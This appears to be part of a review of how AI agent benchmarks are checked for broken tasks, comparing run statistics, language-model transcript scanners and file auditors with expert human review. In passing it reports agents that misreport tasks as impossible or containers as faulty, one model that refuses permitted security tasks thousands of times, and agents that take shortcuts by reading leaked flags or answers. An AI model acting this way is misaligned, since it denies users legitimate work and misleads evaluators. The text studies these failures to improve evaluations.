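The correlation is especially unstable for hard tasks. If only agent 1 in the earlier example passes a task, the correlation is only 0.60, even though a sound, very hard task should produce this result. If only agent 3 passes, it is 0.26, and if only agent 4 passes, it is −0.26. A single lucky run by a middling agent can therefore decide whether the task is flagged.

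One precaution is to require more than one sign that a task is broken. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) combines an item-total correlation with a fitted slope to look for tasks that may be reversed, then resamples the models to check whether the results are stable. This should reduce false alarms, but 11 models is still a small sample.

### Related agents

Even a long leaderboard may contain fewer independent agents than its number of submissions suggests. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop, and many submissions share a model or a scaffold. Of the 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions, 61 name a single identifiable model. Among those 61, Liu and colleagues counted 30 models and 34 scaffolds, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears with nine scaffolds.

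If that model habitually writes dates in a format that a badly written grader happens to accept, all nine agents may pass for the same accidental reason. Their passes would then count as nine separate pieces of evidence in the correlation. Land and Bikel tried to limit this problem by leaving out models whose results were too similar, with a correlation of 0.8 or more, but they say their 114 models still amount to fewer than 114 independent ones.

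Related agents are still worth including because the scaffold makes a big difference to performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Including these agents widens the range of ability the statistics cover, though it does less to reveal faults that favour one model's habits.

### Tasks with no variation

The statistics can't assess a task when every agent gets the same result, as with task C, so they miss impossible tasks and tasks whose grader accepts anything.

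The number of tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails depends on which agents are in the matrix. Across all 134 SWE-bench Verified submissions, only 32 of the 500 tasks have no variation in results. The top ten submissions all pass 285 tasks and all fail 51, leaving 164 with the variation that the statistics require. Older and weaker agents are therefore useful for finding faulty tasks, even when their scores are not otherwise of interest.

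Including weaker agents has a drawback, though. Liu and colleagues found that the tasks on which the top ten agents all get the same result separate strong from weak agents across the whole leaderboard better than the other 164 tasks do. A task can thus have excellent statistics mainly because 2025 agents pass it and 2023 agents don't. If the grader also wrongly rejects a few solutions from the best agents, the overall correlation may barely change.

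One remedy is to list the tasks without variation separately and have someone read them, as Land and Bikel did with questions that every model got wrong. For agent tasks, the list can be long, and many of its tasks may be sound. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 tasks that no agent passed honestly and classifies 78 of them as apparently solvable but unsolved.

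## The case for letting language models read transcripts and task files

Run statistics can show that a task looks odd, but not what is wrong with it. No agent passes the expenses task, and the cause could be a read-only disk, an unstated month format or plain difficulty. Someone has to read the task files or the transcripts to find out which. Few teams have enough people to do this, which is the argument for having language models do it.

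Language models can read transcripts and task files cheaply. UK AISI paid about £30 to have GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, check 90 transcripts for one kind of statement, or about 33p each. At that rate, checking all 6,390 of its transcripts for one thing would cost about £2,100, while a person would need two years of full-time work to read them. The actual cost would probably be lower, because the 90 transcripts came from runs that failed only after using up their whole token budget, and so were among the longest. Reading task files costs even less. Tu and colleagues audited 50 bioinformatics tasks with five models for under $15, or less than 30 cents per task.

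Reading transcripts and task files also takes less data. A scanner can spot a read-only disk in a single run, while correlations need dozens of agents. A file audit needs no runs at all, so a benchmark's authors can use it before release. Unlike a correlation of −0.3, a model's finding comes with a reason and usually a pointer to the evidence, which gives a human reviewer somewhere to start.

### Reading transcripts step by step

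Dubois and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, its American counterpart and several other organisations that evaluate models, collected the current practices for reading transcripts with models. Applied to broken tasks, they come to roughly this:

1. Choose a fault. Read some transcripts by hand, then turn a broad worry ("can I trust this evaluation?") into something that would be visible in a transcript. Signs of a faulty environment include "command not found" errors, timeouts and tool outputs that break off. Signs of a faulty task design include an answer in an unintended place and an agent stuck on a CAPTCHA.
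2. Write a rubric. Define every grade, give examples of what does and doesn't count, and add context that isn't in the transcript, such as the intended solution. For the read-only disk, the grades could be 0 if the agent wrote its files normally, 1 if it hit a write error but got round it, and 2 if nothing it tried worked.
3. Split long transcripts. Models tend to miss things in the middle of long texts, so give the scanner a few messages at a time, or only the relevant type, such as tool outputs.
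4. Scan. Ask for an explanation first and the grade second. The prompt also has to make clear that the job is grading, because some of the scanners that Dubois and colleagues tried carried on with the agent's task instead.
5. Demand cited messages. Scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Having to cite a passage makes this rarer, and a person can check the citation quickly.
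6. Check against labelled samples. People label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's output, and compare. The sample has to include transcripts that the scanner didn't flag. A new model or a new rubric needs a new check.
7. Aggregate by task. Count how many runs of each task have the fault, and for which agents.

How finely to split the transcripts depends on the fault. UK AISI first scanned whole transcripts but got more reliable results scanning one message at a time. That would work for the read-only disk, because one message contains the whole write error. But to catch the unstated month format, the scanner has to compare the instruction with the agent's output and, ideally, with the grader's result. Dubois and colleagues themselves kept transcripts whole when they scanned for refusals, since a model may refuse at first and then do the task.

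Their refusal scanner also shows why the rubric matters. They built it because scores on a set of security tasks were unexpectedly low. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed many that were worded differently, so they wrote a rubric with four grades, from no refusal to a persistent one. While checking the scanner's results, they noticed that some models gave up early and claimed the task was unsolvable or the container was faulty. They changed the rubric to count this as an indirect refusal.

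That choice is sensible for measuring refusals but would be bad for finding broken tasks, because the agent is sometimes right that the container is faulty. A scanner for broken tasks should put such complaints in a separate category so that someone can test them, for example by running the reference solution in the same container.

The last step, aggregation, helps to separate faults in a task from faults in an agent. In this invented example, three agents try each task ten times, and the table shows how many runs the scanner flags for a blocked write:

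| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task D | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Task E | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Task F | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Task D probably has a faulty environment. The problem in task E looks specific to agent 2, which may keep writing to a folder it has no permission to use. The single flag on task F may be a false alarm.

Aggregation also makes random scanner errors less harmful. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of sound runs at random, the chance that it flags three or more of ten sound runs is only about 1%. But many errors aren't random. A scanner that lacks the information that CORE-Bench leaves out packages on purpose will make the same mistake on every run, and the high count will make the false alarm look more convincing.

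### Docent and Inspect Scout

In March 2025, the research organisation Transluce released Docent, a tool for examining agent transcripts. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it summarises transcripts, searches them for anything a user describes in plain words, groups the search results, and lets the user intervene in a run. To test a suspected cause of the agent's behaviour, the user can go back to an earlier point in the run, change a message or a tool's output, and let the agent continue from there.

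Meng and colleagues tried Docent on InterCode, a set of security puzzles in which the agent has to find hidden text called a flag. GPT-4o's solve rate was 68.6% on 79 puzzles with five runs each. The researchers had Docent group the reasons the agent got stuck, saw that many involved missing tools, and then had it group the missing tools. After they installed 14 software packages and turned on network access, the solve rate rose to 78%. Some of that gain might have come from the agent looking up answers, since solutions to at least some of the puzzles are online.

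Eleven puzzles still had no successful run. Meng and colleagues went through these by hand and found four broken ones:

- Two required the agent to look at an image, which its scaffold didn't allow.
- One had an error in the expected flag, involving a backslash, so the correct flag failed.
- One required the name of an internet address's owner, and the owner had changed since the author wrote the answer.

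The agent solved five of the other seven after interventions such as a hint or a correction to its code, and two stayed unsolved. So on InterCode, the model found the missing tools but not the individual broken tasks, which people found.

Docent found a broken task in a version of Cybench, a harder set of security puzzles. A search for unintended shortcuts turned up a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had read the flag in a build file left in the container by accident. Meng and colleagues removed the flag from the tool output the agent had seen and let it continue from there ten times. It failed every time, which is good evidence that the original pass depended on the leak.

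Another intervention tested a fault that would be hard to notice from scores. In one run of AgentHarm, which measures whether agents help with harmful requests, Claude tried to open a file that didn't exist, and the error message included a folder name, "harmful_tools". Claude then refused the request. When Meng and colleagues removed the revealing words from the path, it no longer refused. The leaked folder name had therefore partly caused a refusal that looked like good behaviour.

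These are selected successes, and Meng and colleagues warn that Docent's summaries often contain false positives.

Inspect Scout is an open-source tool that the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs. According to the institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can scan thousands of transcripts in parallel and comes with ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is in a test, and attempts to use unavailable tools. The scanner for missing commands doesn't need a language model because it only matches a fixed error message.

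Scout numbers the messages in each transcript so that scanners can cite them. In an example from Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, a scanner checks whether the assistant refused. It answers "yes" and explains that the refusal is in message 2, with a link to it. Users can also load human labels, and Scout will compare the scanner's results with them.

Run statistics can also help choose which transcripts a model reads. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that the current version of Docent combines database queries with steps in which a model reads. A query can find the tasks where one agent does worse than another, and a model then compares a successful run with a failed one on the same task. If the query looks for tasks that a weak agent passes and a strong one fails, the model reads the runs that make a correlation negative. This saves money because the query is nearly free and the model reads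 only a few transcripts.

### What large-scale reading found

UK AISI wanted to know whether its security evaluation fairly represented nine models (A1 to A4 and B1 to B5). Its staff read a sample of failed transcripts from ten tasks, computed statistics such as transcript length, and then scanned a subset with keyword searches and language models.

Model B4 had the most serious problem. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It typed most of these into the tool for submitting flags, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. All of these runs had counted as ordinary failures in the pass rate. Another model, B5, triggered its developer's usage-policy warning in 31% of its transcripts.

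The scanners found a milder form of giving up. In failed runs, 20% to 60% of the messages from B1, B2 and B3 stated that the task was impossible with the information provided, asked for more information, or gave the user instructions instead of doing the work.

For triage, this study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It found faults in how the agents behaved but reports no broken tasks. Its most important discovery, B4's refusals, didn't need a model, because human reading, transcript lengths and a keyword search were enough to find them. The scanners read only individual messages from a small part of the 6,390 transcripts.

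The findings still matter to anyone who uses run statistics. If B4 refuses a task in all ten attempts, its zeros carry no information about whether the task works. Reading the transcripts can identify such runs, so the maintainers can leave them out of the response matrix.

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent more directly to look for faults in evaluations. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, but they applied their main rubrics to only 1,634 transcripts, from CORE-Bench, SciCode (scientific programming) and AssistantBench (web research). The rubrics covered broken instructions, failed tool calls, attempts to correct errors, attempts to verify answers, shortcuts, and environmental barriers such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

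Agents met at least one environmental barrier in roughly 40% of failed tasks, but the environment was not necessarily at fault in all of them. An agent can get past a barrier and then fail for another reason, and some barriers are there on purpose. Errors were also common in successful runs. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent passed.

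Three other findings are more useful, because each identifies a specific fault:

- In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the expected answer itself, either in a copy of the dataset on the website Hugging Face or in a paper.
- AssistantBench requires a blank answer if the agent can't find the information. The scaffold's instructions required an answer plus a marker for "false". Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer.
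- A scaffold in TAU-bench's official code gave agents worked examples that were actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs, and had to throw out the results.

The second and third of these faults lie in the scaffold or in how it fits the benchmark, so an audit of only the task's own files would miss them. Run statistics might also miss the leaked examples, since an agent that has seen the answers may look like a strong agent.

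### Auditing the task files

BenchGuard, the tool of Tu and colleagues, gives a language model the instruction, environment settings, grader and reference solution in a single prompt. Ordinary code runs some fixed checks at the same time. The prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what the agent has to produce.
2. Check that the reference solution uses the right method and data.
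3. Check that the grader measures what the instruction requires.
4. Look for gaps, contradictions and impossible demands in the instruction.
5. Look for problems in the environment, such as wrong file paths and missing software.
6. Merge duplicates and write the report.

The prompt also includes a list of 14 fault types:

| Part of the task | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Missing requirements; contradictions; infeasible tasks |
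| Environment | Missing software; wrong paths; too few resources |
| Grader | Biased judging model; mismatch with the instruction; incomplete checks; wrong tolerances; no allowance for random variation |
| Reference solution | Wrong logic; wrong handling of data; wrong format |

One fault it found was in a ScienceAgentBench task about drugs. The instruction requires a list of molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text, but the grader checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that follows the instruction will fail. The instruction and the grader each look reasonable alone, and several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch. The benchmark's creators later confirmed it.

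In its last phase, BenchGuard merges findings using what Tu and colleagues call the one-fix test. If one repair would remove several findings, they count as one. For example, the model might report the unstated month format twice, in phase 3 as an overly strict grader and in phase 4 as a gap in the instruction. Stating the format in the instruction would fix both, so the report should list a single fault.

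Each finding has a severity, the evidence and a confidence score from the model. BenchGuard drops findings that score below 0.3 and labels those that score 0.8 or more "Confirmed", which means only that the model was confident. Tu and colleagues note that the scores aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a finding is right 80% of the time, and experts still have to check the findings.

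A single prompt costs little to run and applies the same way to every task, but someone first has to convert the files into a suitable format. Wang and colleagues automated this preparation too in their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses two agents.

The first agent collects the evidence. Given a benchmark's name and web address, it downloads the code, data and paper, then writes and runs a script that lists the parts of every task in a standard form. The list contains short items, such as the instruction, in full and gives the location on disk of large ones. Benchmarks store their tasks in very different ways, so without this step a person would have to prepare each benchmark by hand.

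The second agent does the audit. It can open and search files and run commands, so it can follow a lead from one file to another, which a model answering a single prompt can't do. It reports faults in the instruction, the environment or the evaluation, and counts a wrong reference answer as an evaluation fault. For each finding, it lists the supporting files, explains why the fault matters, and suggests a repair.

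Severity depends on a thought experiment. Suppose five experienced developers in the relevant field received only the instruction. Could most of them reliably produce a solution that the tests accept? The scores are:

- 0 if the instruction is sufficient and the tests are fair.
- 1 (minor) if there is a gap that a competent developer could bridge with deliberate work, though some would guess wrong.
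- 2 (major) if no amount of expertise could make up for what is missing, or if the tests check for something else.

A task that is clear but very hard scores 0, because the developers would fail for lack of skill or time, not because they misunderstood it. A pass rate of zero doesn't distinguish such a task from an unclear one.

The line between minor and major is less clear. In the expenses task, nothing in the instruction would lead most developers to write "2025-03" rather than "March 2025", so the fault looks major. If the list of expenses already used dates like "2025-03-14", many developers would copy that style, and the same omission might count as minor.

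*AgentSuite* (2026) introduces the third tool, COBA (component-based benchmark auditing). COBA looks for mismatches between the parts of a task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It uses fixed rules for some checks and a language model for others.

Combining simple rules with review by a model or a person suits benchmarks in which an agent uses a set of tools, such as those for customer service. Suppose an airline task's expected actions include a call to "cancel_booking", but the environment has no such tool. A rule can catch this every time with very little computation. But a model or a person has to judge whether the customer's request justifies a cancellation under the airline's policy, because that depends on what the request and the policy mean.

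All three tools look for mismatches between parts of a task, so they are weak at catching errors that all the parts share. If an author misunderstands a statistical method and writes the instruction, solution and grader accordingly, the files are consistent but wrong. The auditor can detect the error only if its knowledge of the subject is better than the author's.

### Files alone or files plus runs

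Task files and transcripts reveal different faults, as some of the earlier cases show:

| Fault | In the task files | In the transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Grader expects drug names, instruction requires SMILES | Visible | Clear only if the grader's output is included |
| Lenient grader that no agent has exploited | Visible | Not visible |
| Flag in a build file | Visible | Visible if an agent opens the file |
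| Internet address has changed owner | Usually not visible | Visible if an agent looks it up |
| Scaffold's instructions conflict with the benchmark's | Not visible | Visible |

An auditor can use both transcripts and task files. BenchGuard has an optional mode that adds an agent's program, its result and the grading log to the prompt. The log might show that the grader rejected a correct answer because its lines were in a different order. Adding this material raised the number of known faults that Claude Opus 4.6 found in ScienceAgentBench from 10 to 11 out of 12. On BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, it helped some models and not others.

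In a larger comparison, Wang and colleagues audited eight benchmarks twice, once from the files alone and once with recorded runs added. Adding the runs raised the share of tasks with a major finding by 8.5 percentage points on average, and lowered the share with only minor findings by 2.4 points. Some faults visible only with the runs involved environments that had changed over time, or agents that came across the answer during a run.

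Wang and colleagues also checked how many of the major faults found using both task files and runs were rated major from the files alone. The average was 53%, with a range from 29% to 63% across benchmarks, excluding AIME, a small set of maths problems. The audit of the files alone missed or underrated the rest.

They take the overlap as a sign that file audits are robust, since files alone reveal many of the same serious faults. That is reasonable for a first pass, before any agent has run. But an auditor who finds no faults in a task's files has much weaker grounds for trusting the task than one who has also looked at runs.

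Some of the disagreement may be noise, because a model can rate the same task differently on a second try. Seeing an agent fail might also bias the auditor towards blaming the task. Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that failed runs don't explain the additional findings.

A file-only audit is still useful when runs are available. Ambiguous descriptions and leaked tests showed up mainly when the auditor had only the files, even though the auditor with runs had the same files. A long transcript probably draws attention to what one agent did and away from problems in the files that didn't affect that run. If so, two separate audits should find more problems than a single audit of everything.

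### Flags in 168 benchmarks

File audits cost little, so Wang and colleagues could run one on a scale that people could hardly match. They surveyed 168 benchmarks from recent model releases and the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They audited only the files, and for large benchmarks they sampled the tasks, often 200 of them. The auditor, Claude Opus 4.7, reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

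| Field | Tasks audited | Tasks flagged as major |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and video | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Search and retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Maths | 3,060 | 13.2% |

The kind of fault also varied with the type of task. In maths, where the grader often compares two numbers, 65% of the major findings concerned the instruction. Environment faults were almost absent from plain questions and more common in benchmarks where agents have to run software.

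The overall figure of 25.7% is a poor guide to agent benchmarks, since most of the tasks come from other fields. The share is 16.7% for the agent and coding benchmarks together, but it varies widely among them. The auditor flagged major problems in 44 of 108 tasks in Toolathlon, which tests long tasks with many tools, but in only 5 of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and none of 114 in the telephone-support part of τ²-bench.

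These flags are unconfirmed, and counting flagged tasks can exaggerate the number of separate problems. In PrefCleanBench, the auditor flagged 115 of 116 tasks, which more likely reflects a fault the tasks share, or a benchmark that doesn't fit the auditor's rubric, than 115 separate mistakes. Reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, but the sample came from 12 benchmarks that AI developers often report, so it is weaker evidence about the other 156 benchmarks.

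## The case for keeping people as the judges

Models can flag suspected faults cheaply, but someone still has to decide which are real and what to do about them. Bercovich and others would leave these decisions to people, with good reason, although expert reviewers have missed faults that models later found.

### What the author meant to test

Whether something is a fault depends on what the task's author meant to test. A missing Python package would be a defect in the expenses task but is part of the test in CORE-Bench. The error message in the transcript is the same in both cases, which helps explain the false alarms Mohl and colleagues got.

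A similar problem arose with CVE-Bench, where agents attack vulnerable web applications. The scanners that check whether an agent had access to the answer flagged almost every run, probably because finding hidden information is the point of the benchmark. In one run, the agent broke in with an application's secret key that it had memorized in training. That could be contamination or fair use of public knowledge, which real attackers use too. The scanner results were inconclusive, and the human grader was unsure. The benchmark's developers could settle the question by stating what they want to measure.

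To some extent, this supports writing the intent down rather than having people judge. GPT-5.4 often flagged CORE-Bench's missing packages, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same prompt, correctly treated installing them as part of the task. A sentence of explanation might have corrected GPT-5.4. But knowing the intent doesn't settle every case. Mohl and colleagues found that setup problems were by far the most common reason for failure on CORE-Bench's medium-difficulty tasks. That makes the benchmark less useful for its main aim, testing whether agents can reproduce papers, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

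### Shared blind spots and unreliable confidence

An auditing model may make the same mistake as the agents it audits. Suppose the reference solution for the expenses task skips refunds. If the agents and the auditor also leave refunds out of expenses, the agents will pass and the auditor won't flag the task.

Models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. Accurate models did so substantially more often, as did models with the same developer or base architecture. A more accurate model may therefore be a less independent auditor. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judged the same claims. Their errors had a correlation of 0.25, and the two models wrongly agreed on about 13% of the false claims. At that correlation, a second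 model still catches many of the first model's mistakes, but fewer than an independent reader would.

Neither study involved auditing tasks. In the BixBench audit by Tu and colleagues, all five models completely missed only one of the 24 problems that experts had identified. That is encouraging, but the test could not reveal problems that both the models and the experts missed.

BenchGuard's confidence scores aren't calibrated, so maintainers who want to limit the damage by acting only on high-confidence findings need human labels to calibrate the scores first. If people check 100 findings with a score of 0.9 and 60 are right, maintainers know to treat a score of 0.9 as a 60% chance of being right.

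Asking a second model to check the first model's confident findings may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and Jev, a different kind of model, grade against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when instructed to avoid its known weaknesses. Errors here are departures from the human ratings, so disagreement among the raters may explain part of the overlap.

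### Answering for changes to a benchmark

Removing or rewriting a task changes published scores, and the people who make the change may have a stake in the result. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the agent Biomni Lab, worked with experts to produce a corrected set of 50 BixBench questions. Biomni Lab scored 52.2% on the full benchmark and 88.7% on the corrected set. The other three agents also improved, but none by as much, and Biomni Lab's lead over Claude Code grew from 13 points to 23. The corrections may all be justified, but outsiders need a way to check them, and Phylo published a sheet listing each revision and the problem that prompted it.

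Other maintainers explain their changes too. *ScienceCUA* (2026) documents 37 revised tasks in ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific computer work, and gives the reason for the one task it removed. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) lists corrections to a benchmark of office work and calculates how much they change scores. In one corrected question, the agent had to find the person with the fewest overdue tasks, but the answer key left out everyone who had none.

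A model can draft such explanations but can't take responsibility for them. Tu and colleagues favour automated audits but still recommend that a person approve each repair, because a repair can change what the benchmark measures.

### How careful review works

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives a good example of careful human review. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and experienced software engineers reviewed them as follows:

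1. Before starting, the engineers trained on the benchmark's goals, the types of fault and the borderline cases.
2. Each engineer read the instruction, the tests and the gold patch and formed a judgment. Only then could they use the automated analysis or the transcripts.
3. Five engineers reviewed each task.
4. They gave the task a label and a severity rating, based on concrete evidence.
5. They escalated disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

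This comes to 1,430 reviews, even though the engineers saw only the flagged tasks.

A plausible machine explanation can sway reviewers, so it matters that they form their own judgment before seeing it. Otherwise, it is also harder to measure how well the machine does. Mohl and colleagues' reviewers graded their first set of transcripts without the scanners' output but could see it when they graded the test set. Some of their agreement with the scanners on the test set may therefore come from following the scanners.

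Severity ratings distinguish faults that affect scores from those that don't. Mohl and colleagues used 0 for no evidence of a fault, 1 for a possible fault, 2 for a clear fault that doesn't seem to affect the validity of the evaluation, and 3 for a clear fault that changes who passes. A misspelt column name that every agent works around would probably get a 2, and the unstated month format would get a 3. The reviewers discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

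Reviewers with similar training may also miss the same problems, so it can help to mix backgrounds. For *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about scientific figures, one expert in the relevant discipline and one senior reviewer checked each task. A second senior reviewer, who had not taken part in that task's first review, settled disagreements.

### What expert review missed

The main objection to relying on people is that expert reviewers have missed many faults. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes several rounds of checks. Nine graduate students prepared 106 tasks from the code of published papers. Nine experts, including professors, then filled in a questionnaire about the tasks, and as a result 41 instructions were changed and three tasks were removed. Finally, the students checked tasks they hadn't written and reran the reference solutions. They refined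 29 tasks and dropped one, leaving 102.

BenchGuard then found faults in 12 of the 102 tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12.

One was the task about heart recordings, where the instruction names "ecg_1000hz.csv" but the reference solution reads "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv". Running the reference solution again can't reveal the mismatch, because the program opens its own file regardless of the instruction. The experts saw both the instruction and the program. But on the questionnaire they had to judge whether the program was a valid solution, and an expert thinking about the method could easily answer yes without comparing file names. Someone who tried to solve the task from the instruction alone would have been more likely to notice the mismatch.

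The drug task's grader checks for names instead of SMILES strings. The review questionnaire covered the reference solution, the instruction, useful background knowledge and a rubric for partial credit, but it had no question about the script that decides whether a run passes. OpenAI's procedure, in which every reviewer reads the tests, would have had a better chance of catching the mismatch.

People still had to decide how to repair the task. The team could have changed the grader to accept SMILES strings or changed the instruction to request names. They chose names, according to *D3-Gym* (2026), which introduces the corrected benchmark. This choice slightly changes what the task tests, because an agent no longer has to write out the molecules' structures. Together, the corrections often changed an agent's score by only one or two tasks.

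Having several reviewers per task doesn't guarantee that they catch every fault either. Three experts independently reviewed each task for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and OpenAI later found many more faults. But the later audit also relied on people. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified the faults they reported. More thorough human review can evidently find what an earlier round missed.

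The BixBench example is less certain. One question is about all the genes whose activity differs significantly between groups. The reference program drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, a step missing from the instruction. Dropping samples can change which genes count as significant, so an agent that keeps all the data may get a different answer. All five of BenchGuard's models flagged this, but the experts who worked on the corrected set did not.

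Tu and colleagues call this a "strong possible" inconsistency, because nobody has confirmed that it is a fault. Phylo's experts knew about this kind of problem, since Phylo lists samples removed at someone's "unstated discretion" among the causes of wrong reference answers. They also deliberately left gaps that a competent expert could fill. They may have seen the missing samples and decided that an expert would drop them after a routine quality check. An oversight seems more likely, given that the instruction offers no hint. (Tu and three coauthors list Phylo as an affiliation, so they were criticising their own company's work.)

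Experts can also make unnecessary corrections. In another BixBench question, they added a requirement that the answer be a decimal, not a percentage, although the judging model already accepted both.

### Why authors overlook these faults

Tu and colleagues trace task writers' habit of taking their own choices for granted to two known biases. Solution fixation is trouble seeing alternatives to a solution one has already found, and the curse of knowledge is difficulty imagining what it is like not to know something. After a day of working with "2025-03", the person who wrote the expenses task no longer sees the month format as a choice. The instruction seems complete to that person on rereading because they fill in the format from memory.

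The repairs to ScienceAgentBench fit this explanation. The team fixed nine of the 12 tasks by revising the instruction and three by changing the reference solution or its results. In most cases, the solution apparently did what the authors wanted, but the instruction didn't describe it correctly. This isn't conclusive, because rewriting a sentence is also easier than changing a program.

The explanation works less well for outside reviewers, such as Phylo's experts, who didn't write the reference programs. But a reviewer who reads the solution alongside the instruction can pick up the author's assumptions. OpenAI's procedure has this weakness too, because the engineers saw the gold patch before judging. Reviewers could instead read the instruction and write down what they would produce before opening the solution.

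### Human labels as an imperfect yardstick

When experts miss broken tasks, it is hard to measure how good triage is, because precision and recall usually come from comparing flags with human labels. Suppose a benchmark has 20 broken tasks and the experts find 15 of them. A model flags 16 tasks: 12 of those 15, one broken task that the experts missed, and three sound ones. Measured against the experts' labels, the model has 75% precision and 80% recall, but its true precision is about 81% and its true recall is 65%.

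| | Measured against the experts | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12/16 = 75% | 13/16 = 81% |
| Recall | 12/15 = 80% | 13/20 = 65% |

Precision looks too low because one correct flag counts as a false alarm, and recall looks too high because faults that both the experts and the model missed aren't counted. Mohl and colleagues warn that their human grades may have missed faults and shouldn't be treated as definitive.

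One response is to let people revise their labels. In *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking claims in AI-written research reports, experts first labelled the claims alone. Over several rounds, they then saw AI agents' verdicts and reasoning, and changed their labels when an agent had better evidence. The researchers told the experts that both their own labels and the agents' contained mistakes. The first round preserves an independent human judgment, but a persuasive agent that is wrong could still make the later labels worse.

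Another option is to test a suspected fault by running the grader. In *Veritas* (2026), a model writes some answers that should pass and others that should fail, and the benchmark's own grader scores them. In 72 of 500 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, the judging model changed its verdict on identical input. Identifying this fault requires no human label. In 36 of 106 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the grader gave full marks to the gold patch with one block of changes removed. This is strong evidence that the grader is too lenient, but a person still has to decide whether the instruction required the missing block.

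## Does failure by every strong agent mean a task is broken?

If people make the final decisions, they need to know which tasks to look at first. The tasks that no strong agent passes are an obvious choice. They are easy to list, and correlations can't assess them because their results don't vary.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that write their own tests, advises that if a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, such as 100, a broken task is a more likely cause than an incapable agent. For example, a Terminal-Bench instruction might ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests check only one location.

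This advice is more reliable for simple tasks than for hard ones. Anthropic suggests that teams start with 20 to 50 simple tasks, and if a frontier model never passes a simple task, there is reason to suspect the task is broken. On a benchmark designed to be too hard for current agents, many sound tasks will also have no passes.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a Python project. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI, which had created the benchmark, wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

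It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution ("narrow" tests) | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the instruction doesn't mention ("wide" tests) | 26 | 18.8% |
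| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One task with narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The agent must make pylint's diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who originally fixed the problem wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by that name, which doesn't appear in the instruction. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails because the test file can't load.

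A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has wide tests, which check more than the instruction describes. The instruction describes one problem, that a function for solving xⁿ = a mod p misses the solution 0 when p divides a. The original developer fixed this and two other problems in one change, and the tests cover all three. Models often fix the described problem correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

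The 82 broken tasks are 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI selected and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently but didn't give the cut-off, so o3 may have passed some of them many times. A fault like the one in the pylint task can result in a low pass rate rather than zero, because an agent will sometimes pick the right name by luck.

The audit also has no comparison group, because OpenAI didn't review the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. If 10% of those have serious faults, the tasks o3 struggled with were about six times as likely to have them, but only twice as likely if the figure is 30%. The unreviewed tasks probably have fewer tests that reject correct work, since o3 passes them reliably, but they could easily have tests that are too lenient. Because any faults in these tasks weren't counted, 16.4% is a lower bound on the share of tasks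 with serious faults in the whole benchmark.

### A lower estimate from Epoch AI

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain (2025) had estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that only 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions solved raised the estimate to 10%.

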